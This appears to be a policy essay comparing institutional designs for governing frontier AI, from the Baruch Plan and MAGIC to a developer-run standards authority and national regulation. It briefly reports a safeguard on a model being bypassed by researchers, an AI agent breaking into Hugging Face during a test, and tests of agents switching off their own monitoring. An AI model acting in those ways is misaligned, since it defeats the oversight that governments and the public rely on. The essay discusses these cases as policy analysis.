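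Balakrishnan presented the convention as one option among several. Accounts of the speech differ on how many institutions Singapore wants. Balakrishnan spoke of being ready to create "new institutions, if necessary", and the newspaper's summary also uses the plural. But he said more specifically that the world "may also need an international institution" to perform some of the functions of existing bodies that set common technical standards, such as ITU and the IAEA. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) likewise refers to "potentially a new international institution". The best reading is that Singapore tentatively suggested one institution that would do some of the work of ITU and the IAEA.

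An AI institution modelled on ITU would write standards and leave verification to others, while one modelled on the IAEA would do both. Balakrishnan emphasised common technical standards, which is closer to the ITU model, but also called for rigorous testing before deployment and for ways to intervene when autonomous systems misbehave. Balakrishnan did not assign those tasks to the new institution in the speech.

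Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Singapore's proposal is therefore to agree on rules for the companies and states that will continue to build frontier AI. Singapore also insists that every state should have a meaningful stake, whatever its wealth or the strength of its models. Reserving board seats for leading AI countries would be compatible with that only if other countries had enough seats to influence decisions.

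### How the bodies would work together

All four designs keep standard-setting apart from building AI. Only the design by Trager and colleagues also offers a clear way to separate standards from verification, and that separation is optional. The table compares the international body in each design.

| | Belfield | Trager and colleagues | The Call | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Not specified | A mixed board, which could elect staff for limited terms | Not specified | Not specified, but every state should have a stake |
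| Access to models | Remote monitoring, and later visits to data centres | Mostly through national regulators | Enough access for qualified evaluators | Not specified |
| Power to halt | None of its own, unless it holds a key to the chips | None | None | Not specified |
| After a serious breach | Members stop exporting advanced chips to the country | Members restrict trade with the country | States meet | Not specified |
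| Standards and verification | Same body | One body or two | Same body, though states might do the checking | Depends on which functions it copies |

Belfield's agency and the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose do not need the power to halt training, because other bodies act on their findings. The links between these bodies therefore matter as much as the bodies themselves. If a country's laws required it to restrict trade with any uncertified state, a negative finding would have consequences even when the government would rather ignore it, but if ministers had to decide each time, a powerful country could lobby them one by one.

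None of the designs settles who would pay for the international body. Belfield discusses how allies and companies could share the cost of the joint project, but not how the agency would be funded. Fixed contributions from states would give the standard-setters some independence, while a government that voluntarily paid most of the costs could threaten to stop. Charging countries for monitoring their companies would also give the organisation a reason to keep those countries happy.

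The proposed designs also lack an appeals process. A country could lose certification, and with it billions of dollars in trade, because inspectors thought its regulator was too weak, and it would want someone else to review that judgement. Belfield would let states reconsider once a country had come back into compliance, but that helps only a country that accepts the finding. A separated design could send a disagreement like the one over the Fable jailbreak to a small panel that neither wrote the standard nor applied it. The panel could have a deadline of a few days, with a rule on whether the model stays off in the meantime.

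## The case for one body that controls development and sets the rules

Separating standard-setting from development means assuming that people who do not build a dangerous technology can still check it well enough. In early 1946, five American consultants rejected that assumption for atomic energy. They proposed a single international authority that would do the dangerous work itself, and some recent proposals for AI follow the same reasoning.

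### Why inspectors alone would fail

The consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, advised a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson, so their plan is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits it mainly to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) begins with the obvious scheme, in which countries would run their own nuclear plants, promise not to make bombs and admit international inspectors.

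Much of the work needed for nuclear power is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors at a legal plant would have to be sure that nobody was diverting material from it. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked.

Barnard and colleagues doubted that good people would want to be inspectors, and expected the job to attract the kind of recruit who had once joined the prohibition squads. The work consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith, which gave inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Airlines, by contrast, had drawn able young staff because their field was growing.

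Inspectors would also fall behind. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and a country with a new method would try to hide it. Barnard and colleagues concluded that the controlling agency had to know as much as the operators, and could do so only by doing its own research and development. This included research on atomic explosives, because they thought it dangerous not to know what weapons were possible.

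### The Atomic Development Authority

The proposed Atomic Development Authority would both develop atomic energy and help write the rules for it. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence from the Authority, such as running small research reactors. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which was hard to turn into a bomb. It would also keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous work, although its charter might require governments to approve some changes.

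This arrangement would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owner planned to do with the ore.

Much of the inspection would happen during other work. An engineer who came to advise on a licensed reactor would notice if someone had altered it. The Authority could also design its own operations to be easy to audit, for example by not mining uranium deposits whose output would be hard to track.

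Barnard and colleagues saw a danger in giving the Authority so much power. They wanted it to take over only the activities that security required, and to spread its plants among countries so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no advantage. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would supervise the Authority through budgets and investigations, much as Congress supervises American agencies. The Authority might have to convince the International Court before entering a suspected site to which it had no right of access.

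### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The plan kept the Authority's double role but added penalties, agreed in advance by governments, for any country that built a bomb, seized one of the Authority's plants or ran a dangerous project without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Barnard and colleagues had relied more on early warning, which would give other countries time to respond.

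Baruch also said that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. Doubts had surfaced within weeks of the consultants' report. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves gathered Manhattan Project scientists in April to assess how much safety denaturing provided. Less than three months after the report, part of the line the consultants had drawn between safe and dangerous work was in doubt. They had expected the line to move, which was one reason they wanted an expert body to keep reviewing it.

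The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as Smith (1946) reported in a US diplomatic telegram. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan outright. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, explains that the Authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States could count on a majority. The timing also favoured the United States, because the Authority would have begun by surveying and taking control of other countries' uranium, while the Americans would have kept their bombs until the control system was working.

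A fairer voting rule might not have saved the plan. The Soviet documents described in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a combined body would have worked. It does show how much such a body requires of states, which have to hand over their plants as well as open them to inspection. States eventually created the IAEA, which inspects national programmes without owning them.

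### From atoms to AI

The closest AI equivalent is the plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) for a single laboratory with a legal monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do. Member states would ban all other training runs above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ operations. A model of that size needs only a licence in Trager and colleagues' example, whereas MAGIC's rules would have stopped any company from training even GPT-4.

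Cloud providers would have to refuse the banned training runs, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Members would later track advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries outside the agreement. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs with limits that its scientists could understand and prove. If they could not prove that a design was safe, they would stop building until someone made a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global cap on computing power, and would let world leaders and AI experts decide when further development was safe.

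Other proposals use the name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share machines that none could afford alone. The name does not reliably indicate what a proposal would do. CERN is not a regulator and, as Chatham House points out, has concentrated on basic science rather than technical standards. Chatham House's analysis considers an AI version that would only research safety, producing tests and auditing tools for others to use.

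*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European laboratory that also builds powerful general-purpose models, at a cost of €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would follow the EU's code of practice and any industry-wide standards, and would have no authority over other developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for middle-sized powers that do not want to depend on American or Chinese AI.

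Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, describes a more ambitious version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Companies and countries would gradually merge their frontier work into one civilian project. They would first secure their chips and data centres, then agree on a plan for scaling AI safely, and only then build more capable models together. Brundage relies on the project's lead over outsiders to restrain them and does not propose a ban.

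Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposal on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States and eight allies would be the founding members. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project, and countries that kept training them would lose access to AI-related trade.

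| Proposal | Main work | Rules for developers outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Build the most advanced AI, with safety first | A ban on training above a threshold |
| Forethought | Build AGI through contracted companies | A ban in member countries and trade penalties elsewhere |
| Brundage | Merge existing frontier projects | None, but participants share a safety plan |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Build frontier models for middle-sized powers | None |
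| Petropoulos and colleagues | Research and build trustworthy AI | None |
| Chatham House | Research safety | None |

Only the first two designs fully combine control of development with rule-setting. A government could support any of the others and still want a separate body to write the standards.

Collaboration among AI developers has some support inside the industry. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other large company agreed to one. Hassabis said he thought he would, and spoke of an old dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

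### How the argument works

One argument for combining the roles is that a body that develops AI may know more about the systems it sets rules for. The people who train a model are the first to see what it can do, and they know which shortcuts a careless developer might take. A body that only does safety research would depend on companies for this information, and Chatham House warns that even when companies publish their findings, outsiders learn of them late. The body's researchers might also learn less than they would by working beside the engineers.

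That knowledge is more useful if someone can act on it quickly. Hausenloy and colleagues reject audits of finished models because a model could become dangerous during training. Suppose a 90-day run produces an alarming test result on day 30. Staff with authority over the run could stop it that afternoon. If an outside regulator took two weeks to decide, almost a sixth of the training could happen before the decision. A separated design could avoid this by making the laboratory pause during reviews, but slow reviews would then leave very expensive computers idle.

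A combined body can also consider safety when it chooses which technology to develop. An outside standard-setter can require a test, but it usually has to take the model's basic design as given. MAGIC could abandon a powerful design because its scientists did not understand it, just as the Atomic Development Authority could have left an awkward uranium deposit in the ground. The same people would write the rules and make the engineering decisions, so nobody would have to translate one into the other or argue about what "adequate" testing meant.

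The last part of the argument is that there would be no rival developers to supervise. Suppose countries allow 100 large training runs a year and two of them break the safety rules. If inspections flag nine in ten of the bad runs and one in ten of the good ones, they will raise about 12 alarms, and fewer than two will be correct. If only one laboratory may train models of that size, any such run elsewhere is a violation, so inspectors need to measure its size but don't have to assess its safety.

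A monopoly would also have time to be careful. Brundage expects a project with a long lead to slow down when safety requires it, because a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether. According to Forethought's plan, being able to pause for just a few months could be extremely valuable.

The benefit of more time to be careful depends on who joins. Forethought's project would leave China free to stay outside, so the project would need to keep its lead. The plan calls for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place. The author accepts that this would speed up AI development, so the race would get faster before the project could allow more time for caution.

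The arguments from knowledge, speed and design favour having one body both develop AI and set its safety standard, though they are weaker if a separate agency's staff can work inside the laboratory and order a pause. The fourth argument, removing rivals, supports only a monopoly on development, because states could ban outside training and still have a separate agency set the rules for the one remaining laboratory.

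### Who checks the authority?

If outsiders cannot judge dangerous work without doing it themselves, as the argument from knowledge holds, then the Security Council could not have judged the Atomic Development Authority. Its members could have cut the budget or questioned the director, but they would have relied on the Authority's scientists to tell them what was dangerous. Barnard and colleagues thought supervision through budgets and investigations would be enough. If they were right, outsiders can apparently learn a good deal about dangerous work without doing it, which weakens the argument.

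Secrecy would make the problem worse. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments on an isolated network, and could go to prison for revealing classified information. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a monitoring agency that would make sure developers used the best safety methods, but they do not say whether it would be independent of MAGIC. They also consider spreading the work across fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, mainly to encourage new ideas. The laboratories could also check one another's results, though more people would then have access to the secrets.

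Brundage prefers openness about how the project is run, with strong protection for whistleblowers and removal of leaders who deceive the public. These measures would help more against dishonesty than against a mistake that everyone in the project shared.

A body that alone controlled the most capable AI could become more powerful than the governments that created it. Brundage proposes keeping the technology in one project but spreading the decisions widely. Higher-stakes choices would need approval from more groups, and randomly chosen people might make some of these choices, since they would have no company or country to favour. Brundage admits that a poorly designed project could make the concentration of power much worse.

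Forethought's voting rules show how hard it is to share power and still attract the leading country. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Four of the nine founders could therefore block a release, and so could the United States alone, because the others would have only 48% of the votes. The examples of major decisions do not include starting a new training run.

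Gromyko's complaint about an American majority would apply here more directly than in 1946. The plan encourages China to join, but on terms that would give the United States more votes than all other members combined.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, all the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. If any founder could use a kill switch alone, any one of nine governments could shut the project down, but if they had to act together, the United States could block a shutdown. Spreading the data centres would protect members less than spreading reactors would have, because whoever obtained a complete copy of the model could run it on other computers.

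MAGIC would judge its own models and also have an interest in the rules for everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the training threshold to fall as better methods let developers do more with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 10²¹ within ten years. Each reduction might be justified, but it would also extend MAGIC's monopoly to smaller projects, and outsiders could not easily tell which was the reason for it.

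### Separation inside one organisation

Supporters of a single body usually reply that a laboratory can separate the people who build AI from the people who check it. Petropoulos and colleagues give the most detailed version of this proposal, in which a board of governments sits at the top and two expert boards do not answer to the laboratory's managers.

| Board | Who chooses its members | What it does | Can it stop a model? |
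|---|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | Member countries nominate them, and a supermajority approves | Appoints the director and approves major scaling and release decisions | Yes |
| Mission Alignment Board | The governments' board at first; later, members propose their own successors for its approval | Audits the laboratory and publishes some of the findings | No |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | The governments' board | Helps write the safety framework, audits it and advises on releases | No |

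These boards would deal with some of the problems that supporters of separation raise. A manager who wanted to release a model early could not dismiss the experts who objected. Published audits would let outsiders see some of the work that funders normally miss, and the experts would be close enough to the laboratory to understand it. Staggered terms would keep experienced people on both boards.

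The arrangement protects the checkers from the managers, but not from the governments that pay for the laboratory. After spending more than €30 billion, those governments would have their own reasons to want a successful model. They would choose or approve every member of the expert boards, and no outside body would formally oversee them. The Scaling and Deployment Board would also audit a framework it had helped to write, so it might again overlook a danger it had missed while drafting.

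CERN's council gives each member state one vote and decides by simple majority, which offers some protection against domination by one member. Chatham House thinks the broad membership also helps keep special interests from taking over. Petropoulos and colleagues would give more voting weight to countries that invest more. This would make large contributions more attractive but also give the biggest funders more say over safety.

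Their laboratory would also operate under EU law and follow standards that other people had written, a protection MAGIC would lack. The internal boards would supplement those outside rules. If MAGIC copied the boards but wrote its own rules, board members would have no independent standard to point to when the governments above them disagreed.

### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Some critics think that a joint laboratory would distract governments from creating an inspectorate, because they believe AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement than from a lack of research. Governments find it easiest to support a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but this would add another developer while the existing ones carried on as before. A project that replaced those companies might do much more for safety, but governments able to force them to merge could also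 impose limits on them and send inspectors to enforce those limits.

Figures on computing power give some support to this view. According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000, almost 14 times as much. A laboratory that began so far behind would need most of its money and talent just to stay competitive. Chatham House has a related worry that a focus on technical fixes at safety laboratories could draw attention away from regulation and accountability.

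Abecassis and colleagues could reply that they mainly want their members to have AI that no foreign government can cut off, which an inspectorate would not provide. Hausenloy and colleagues say that an auditing body modelled on the IAEA could work alongside MAGIC. Governments would have to build much of that inspectorate before MAGIC's monopoly could be effective, because its members would need to verify that nobody else was training large models.

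## The case for standards written by the developers

A joint laboratory with a monopoly would take frontier AI away from the companies that now build it. Those companies want to keep building it and to set common safety standards through a body they would fund. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, examines their records and disciplines those that break the rules. The firms fund it, mainly through fees. People from outside the securities industry hold more seats on its board than people from inside it. Member firms elect some of the industry's representatives, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms.

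FINRA can fine a firm, suspend or expel it, and bar an individual from the business, but it can't send anyone to prison. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can amend the rules itself. A broker's competitors help to fund FINRA, but a broker that FINRA penalizes can appeal to the SEC, which can cancel or reduce the penalty.

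### The Hassabis framework

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026 that the United States should create a similar body for AI. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid experts and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

The body would set threshold scores on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as frontier. Developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology, and for signs that an agent deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests.

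At first the developers would help design the tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The requirement would cover foreign models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Less capable models would be exempt.

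The essay calls for a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis went further and proposed an independent majority alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. He did not say who would choose the independent members.

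In its later form, the body would write the standard, run the test and bar failing models from the American market. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. No single company would control it, but it would have some power over development as well as standards, so the design only partly separates the two.

Hassabis's definition of a frontier model could also exempt dangerous models from testing. If the qualifying scores rise as the best models improve, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon might need testing in 2027 and be exempt in 2028, despite being no safer. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this.

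Claude Fable 5 is a useful test of the framework. TechCentral reported that, by Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard just by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Testers with 30 days might well have tried the same request, but they would still have needed an agreed scale for judging how serious the result was, and nobody had one in June. Even if the model had passed, the Commerce Department could still have used its export-control powers.

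### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Developers had commercial reasons to want a predictable test. After the Fable episode, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government, and released it to the public after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote in August that the administration was regularly blocking releases based on unspecified criteria. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's plan.

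The companies had already worked together on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop best practices and promote safety research, standards and independent evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). By July 2026, Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it. Members use the Forum to share good practice, but a developer does not need its approval to release a model.

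The new body was supposed to have federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would build voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support" (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Six days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

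By 24 September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan, citing people familiar with it. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, Stan writes, but nobody has specified its enforcement powers.

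The Authority would therefore copy FINRA but lack the SEC supervision and legally required membership that give FINRA its power. A developer could leave the Authority and keep selling its models, whereas a broker that FINRA expels loses its business.

| Body | Government's part | What happens to a firm that fails or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The SEC supervises it | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |
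| Hassabis's body, at first | Federal oversight | No set penalty |
| Hassabis's body, later | Federal oversight, with a compulsory test | Its model stays out of the US market |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None planned | Not announced |
| Amodei's proposed agency | It would be part of the government | The agency blocks the model's release |

Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but still chairs Google DeepMind, and has promised to spend more time on policy. On 4 December he backed the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace in front of executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles make developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but they are not meant to shape future regulation.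 They cannot replace the Authority's testing standards.

### OpenAI's plan for international standards

OpenAI also wants standards that cross borders. On 21 September it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which asks the United States to lead the work. Much of the document concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet, and that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely.

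The standards would give countries common ways to measure AI capabilities, progress towards self-improvement and the adequacy of safeguards. They would also specify when a problem with human oversight should trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

Another part would classify incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test. One country might treat that as a cyberattack, while another might not require a report because OpenAI had not released the model. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*) that the company wants shared definitions for incidents both in testing and after release.

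Government testing institutes would develop the standards, with America's CAISI coordinating. OpenAI names institutes in ten other countries, not including China. Eight of those countries belong to the existing international network, and the other two are Germany and India.

OpenAI did not intend these standards to create licences, compulsory pre-release reviews or approval requirements. Each government would decide whether to put them into its own law, which makes this a fully separated design. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a stronger proposal that Altman had made earlier in the *Financial Times*, for a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Under the September plan, only national laws could make the standards binding. Lehane wants Congress to pass such a law, with mandatory safety requirements and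 independent assessments.

Altman took the plan to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman told its members that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He also said "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

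A standard would have to turn Altman's principle into something testers can check. For example, they might count how often an agent tries to switch off its own monitoring. To be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 0.1% of trials, they would need about 3,000 independent trials with no attempts. Even that would not prove the rate was zero. Someone has to decide how much remaining risk to accept, and much of the disagreement over developers' standards is about who should decide.

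### Expertise and speed

Supporters of an industry body argue that developers know the most about frontier models and can pay for the people and computers needed to test them. A government agency might struggle to match the salaries developers pay. Developers also see new problems first. Lehane wants industry standards to begin with monitoring because agents now work for long periods with powerful tools. OpenAI has already strengthened its monitoring of agents during training and evaluation.

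An industry body could also change its tests quickly. Under Hassabis's timetable, it could update them twelve times in the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow for bringing one standard to its final vote. Developers already have seats on some technical committees, but their experts have to work at the committee's pace.

The case for starting now is that the realistic alternative may be no common standard at all. Lehane acknowledges that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules. A shared test would at least let outsiders compare companies' results, and it could be running before Congress acts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected outside testing to produce standards that could inform policy.

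Lehane says industry standards should complement binding law, not replace it. OpenAI has acted on this to some extent by endorsing California bills that would designate independent organisations to assess AI risks and require AI auditors to register. If those bills became law, the Authority's auditors might have to meet a state's requirements as well as those of the companies that certified them.

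### Developers as their own judges

Critics accept that developers have the expertise but do not want them to set their own limits. ARI argues that those who might gain from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". It says developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year and have allegedly reinterpreted requirements they set themselves. It proposes instead that the federal government set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework, with developers advising on the details.

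An independent majority on the board and secret tests would each partly answer this criticism, but the Authority would still depend on the companies for funding. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the costs equally, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. FINRA's board does not face that threat, because a brokerage that left would normally have to give up its business with the public. Binding commitments to pay for several years would help, but the companies would have to agree to them before they knew how strict the Authority would be.

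Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect most small developers, and Altman told the Security Council that standards should not entrench established companies. But a newcomer would lose the exemption just as it caught up with those companies. If testing cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on testing, while one with $50 million would spend 10%.

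The cartel accusation would be harder to answer if the Authority coordinated a slowdown. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and the three companies would have no public supervisor to confirm that safety was the real reason for slowing down.

Another criticism is that a voluntary body might make binding rules less likely. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, warned that a process limited to the companies would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Brookings (2026), the think tank where Wheeler is a fellow, published an article urging the G7 to accept the developers' offer of standards but make the standards enforceable. Lehane's support for legislation is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wants to avoid regulation, although backing a law in principle commits the company to little until a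 bill sets a strict threshold.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Security Council, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If he is right, developers can be more careful without waiting for a new body. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again. A common standard would still make it easier to see whether a company had slowed down enough.

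### Amodei's federal agency

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have the final say. In June 2026 he proposed a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies aircraft designs, but it relied heavily on Boeing's own staff when it approved the 737 Max. Congress would give the AI agency the power, from its first day, to block unsafe models. Developers could not weaken the agency by leaving or withholding their fees.

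Passing the necessary law could take years, and the White House has resisted the idea. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would be no AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. A regulator could also come under political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House.

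The same objection applies to Hassabis's original plan, since the body he proposed would have answered to the US government. The Standards Authority as now planned would avoid the objection, but only by giving up the government's power to compel anyone. Supporters of Amodei's agency can reply that a statute could require the agency to publish reasons for its decisions and allow appeals to a court.

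Anthropic is helping to plan the Authority while its chief executive calls for an agency. The two positions are compatible because the Authority could develop tests now for a future agency to adopt. Whether that counted as regulatory capture would depend largely on who set the pass mark. Engineers at Google and OpenAI may be the best people to design a test of hacking ability, but that does not qualify them to decide how much of it the public should tolerate.

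### Reaching Chinese developers

Hassabis wants the same tests for every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but he did not explain how a body based in the United States would get Chinese developers to take part. Access to the American market would give the body some leverage over a company that sold an online service there, but much less over a developer that gave its model away. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, argues that broad access makes AI more secure, and he released Zhipu's latest model as open source.

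American law could stop US cloud companies from hosting an open Chinese model that had not passed the test, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded or prevent their use in other countries. Testers could examine an open model without its developer's permission, but only after its release, when a bad result would come too late to keep the weights private.

A Chinese company would also have good reasons not to hand over an unreleased model 30 days early. The company's main competitors would fund the Authority, and one of them has campaigned to limit the company's supply of chips. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) reported that when Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, Chinese state media called it a disguised attempt to contain China's technological progress. OpenAI's appeal to Washington may have added to the suspicion. OpenAI wrote that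 American leadership would determine whether AI "strengthens the networks that the United States and its allies already have", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*.

Direct talks between governments look more promising. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. That week China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Both governments could use a common scale for incidents without either joining the other's standards body.

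The Authority could also offer its tests to SC 42, an ISO and IEC committee in which China has a vote. If Beijing then made a test compulsory, a Chinese regulator could run it without letting Americans see the model. Washington would have to decide whether to believe the results, and Beijing whether to trust tests that American companies had written and paid for.

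## The case for leaving authority with national governments

A standard written by developers still needs someone to enforce it. The United States holds that only national governments should do this, and that no new international organisation should set or enforce AI rules. Whether to separate standard-setting from control of AI development then becomes a question within each country, where one ministry may want strict tests and another a bigger AI industry.

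### Washington and Beijing at the Security Council

While Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that laboratories should not decide alone, Michael Kratsios of the White House wanted elected national governments to decide. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he said that Americans' representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf" and told other countries to do the same for their own people. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he added. As examples of what national government was already doing, he cited testing with frontier laboratories and clearinghouses that coordinate fixes for software flaws.

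American officials had given two reasons for this position earlier in the year. The first was that a central body would be slow and delay AI's benefits. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* quotes Kratsios as saying in February that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control". The second was distrust of the members. When the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel that month, its delegate Lauren Lovelace said the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported.

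The worry about members has some force against WAICO, with its equal votes, but much less against a panel that only summarises research.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that "certain major Powers" were using monopoly to keep their technological edge. He warned that rival blocs would produce fragmented technical standards and incompatible systems, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, a position that a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated that month in Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

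The two governments' positions are closer in practice than in their speeches. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Fu also said that every state may choose its own AI technology, products and services. An international licensing authority would restrict that choice. WAICO, the body China proposed, has no power to restrict it.

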